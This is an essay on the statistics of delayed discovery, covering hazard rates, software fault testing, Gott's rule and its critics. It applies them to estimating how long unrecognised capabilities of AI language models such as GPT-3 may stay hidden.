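A mixture of items that are easy and hard to find could explain why the hazard rate falls for both papers and inventions. Suppose half the items in a group have a constant rate of 100% a year, which means an average wait of one year, and the other half have a constant rate of 2% a year. The group's overall rate would fall towards 2% as the easy items were found.

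| Years elapsed | Easy items left (share of original group) | Hard items left (share of original group) | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 1 | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 47% | 7% |
| 10 | almost none | 41% | 2% |

After three years, only 5% of the remaining items are easy. The average rate is then 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 7%, although no item's own rate has changed.

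The average discovery rate can fall even while some items are getting easier to find. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a mixture of items with a constant rate and items whose rate starts at zero and rises, as it might for inventions that need several other advances first. In this family of mixtures, the combined rate always falls at first, because the constant-rate items leave the pool early, and rises again later.

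Software testing shows the same effect with fewer complications, because testers can log every failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system whose faults were fixed as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the expected running time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the testers were left with those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

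### Counting tries instead of years

A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running needn't stay hidden for long. If a million computers run the program all the time, one of them should hit the fault about every two days. Searches in general work in much the same way:

hazard rate = tries per year × chance that a try succeeds

Suppose each try has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the capability. With 10,000 tries a year, the hazard rate is 1% a year and the mean wait is a century. With 100 million tries a year, the mean wait is under four days.

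If the number of tries per year grows, calendar time becomes a poor guide to how many have been made. At a steady 10,000 tries a year, reaching a million takes a century, but if the yearly number doubles each year, the total passes a million in the seventh year. A rapid increase in searching can therefore uncover things of very different ages at about the same time. The 15 papers that Ke and colleagues ranked highest came out between 1901 and 1958, but for 13 of them, citations began to rise sharply only between 1994 and 2007. More than half concern surfaces, thin films or small particles, so growing interest in such materials probably drew attention to several of them. The growing number of papers, and therefore of citations, must also have helped.

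In the formula, every try counts as a fresh one, but most everyday use of an AI model is repetitive, with millions of people asking for similar emails, summaries and homework answers. If only one request in 10,000 comes close to the conditions that would reveal an ability, 100 million requests contain 10,000 useful tries, and the mean wait is again a century. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. Automated tools likewise missed the old flaw in FFmpeg because they kept repeating a kind of test that couldn't show it.

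Someone also has to recognise a success, which Swift and White failed to do when they measured magnesium diboride. So the hazard rate has to be multiplied by the chance that whoever sees the result understands it. If that chance is one in a hundred, a mean wait of under four days becomes a year. If nobody could recognise the result, more tries make no difference. For instance, a user might dismiss a language model's correct answer as a mistake because it contradicts what experts believe.

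AI agents can make many more tries than people, and their operators can tell them to vary the tries. This helps most where a computer can confirm a success, as it usually can with a software flaw. Elsewhere, people may not be able to check the results fast enough. Suppose agents make 100 million tries a year and flag a million results as promising, including all 100 real successes. If people can check only 1,000 of the flagged results a year, they will find a real success about once a decade. Google DeepMind's team had this difficulty when it searched the Erdős problems, because most of the answers it had to check were wrong. Copies of one AI model may also try much the same things, in which case a thousand agents would explore far less than a thousand different people.

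### What a quiet period shows

If people have looked for something for years without finding it, how much longer is it likely to stay hidden? The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that needs only the length of the wait so far. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, assumes that the present is not a special moment, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of the wait and its end. Suppose the wait has lasted T years. It will last at least another t years only if the present falls within the first T/(T + t) of the whole, so

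chance of staying unfound for another t years = T / (T + t)

A capability that has gone unrecognised for six years has a 50% chance of staying unrecognised for another six years, a 25% chance for another 18 and a 10% chance for another 54.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula by a different method. They imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a second quiet decade is 2/3 if the first counts as one trial, but 11/21, or 52%, if it counts as ten one-year trials. As the trials are made shorter, the chance falls towards 1/2, the same as Gott's. The calculation assumes that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and in effect adds one imaginary earthquake to the record, which makes very low rates look unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil therefore warn that their rule does badly when there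 is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

Gott's rule gives a 95% chance that something will continue for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it has already lasted. He tested it on the 313 national leaders in power on 27 May 1993. By July 2003, it had proved right for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, with one undecided. But the ranges it gives are very wide. For President Bill Clinton, then 127 days into the job, the range was 3 to 4,953 more days. An estimate based on the US Constitution and the record of earlier presidents gave 226 to 2,796 more days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days later. Gott accepts that such records can give better estimates than his rule.

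The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's rule is often useless for prediction. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argues that it works for something whose age is unknown, but that once the age is known, predictions should depend on how long such things usually last. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would die before reaching twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott refused, saying the rule applied to a dog picked at random, not to the oldest ones. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

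Software flaws also have a typical lifetime, and Gott's rule predicts it poorly. According to figures in SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a third of the flaws in RAND's data that were still secret after 1.51 years remained secret until 9.5 years. Gott's rule predicts 16%, while a constant rate of discovery with a mean wait of 6.9 years predicts 31%.

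The rule fits inventions better, as they have no obvious typical wait. On Brian Potter's list, 60 inventions had still not been made 50 years after their earliest plausible date. After 100 years the number was 30, exactly half, as the rule predicts. The rule predicts three after 1,000 years, and the actual number was eight. But the list includes only things that were eventually invented, so it leaves out any that are still waiting.

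Monton and Roush (2001) object in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that Gott assumes that whatever he makes predictions about must end. If we applied his rule to medical papers that have been ignored for five years, we would expect half to be noticed within another five, but no more than a few in a thousand are. Likewise, a long search for an ability in an AI model may have failed because the model doesn't have it.

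Gott wouldn't use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see it begin. The rule is equally unsuitable for an AI model in its first weeks, when people have just started to try it.

Counting tries instead of years makes the rule more useful for AI. Suppose people have searched a model for six years, doubling the number of tries each year. The seventh year will then bring slightly more tries than the first six combined, so the chance that an ability stays hidden through that year is about 50%. Counting years would give 6/7, or 86%. If nearly everyone has moved on to newer models, another year could easily pass without anyone finding a new ability in the old one, even if it has some.

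### Only six and a half years of evidence

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, so any delay measured so far for GPT-3 or a later model can be at most about six and a half years. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the limit is under four years.

This makes long waits very hard to measure. Suppose GPT-3 had many hidden abilities and people kept searching for them at a steady rate.

| True mean wait | Share found by now | Average lag of those found |
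|---|---|---|
| 1 year | almost all | 1.0 years |
| 20 years | 28% | 3.1 years |
| 100 years | 6% | 3.2 years |

The average delay among capabilities already found would be nearly the same whether the true average for all capabilities was 20 years or 100. With the longer average, more capabilities would still be undiscovered, but nobody can count those.

The known lags for GPT-3 and later models range from one month to two years. They look more like the first row than the other two, which is some evidence that people find many abilities quickly. But there are only a handful of cases, and people tend to stop searching a model for abilities once a better one appears. That would leave few long lags on record even if many remained hidden.

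### What separates short waits from long ones

People find things much sooner once they know what to look for. The first laser came 17 months after Townes and Schawlow published their analysis of how to build one. Soon after researchers discovered that DDT kills insects, they found that an even older compound does too.

Obvious demand also shortens the delay. Roots of Progress notes that successful ride-sharing apps appeared only several years after the first popular smartphones. Disapproval can cancel out this effect, as it may have done in the 1600s, when people still frowned on labour-saving devices.

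An easy test shortens the delay only if someone tries it on the right thing. Magnesium diboride's superconductivity went unrecognised for almost 50 years because physicists kept testing other kinds of compounds. GPT-3's early users, some of whom were playing a game, tried more varied prompts and found its step-by-step reasoning long before researchers who relied on the standard tests recognised it.

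Adding people doesn't necessarily add variety, or even lead to more searching. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) studied flaws in several large collections of free software. The average life of a flaw ranged from 847 days in one collection to 1,473 in another. Across all the collections, the average rose in recent years from 1,056 days to 1,956, even though the communities around the software had become more active. Perhaps most of the extra people weren't looking for flaws. But better searching could also explain the rise, because finding older flaws raises the average age of those found.

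Long waits are also common when the people who have a result and the people who could use it work in different fields. Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index received few citations for almost 50 years. Ke and colleagues trace the eventual rise to his later articles, which influential authors cited in separate debates about networks and the misuse of journal rankings. Even famous scientists' papers can go largely uncited for decades. Citations to a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein and two colleagues did not take off until 1994.

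Publishing a result doesn't ensure that the right people will read it. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues (2020) of the US patent office's switch to publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. The number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%. Most of the inventors who duplicated a pending application would apparently have done so even if they could have looked it up.
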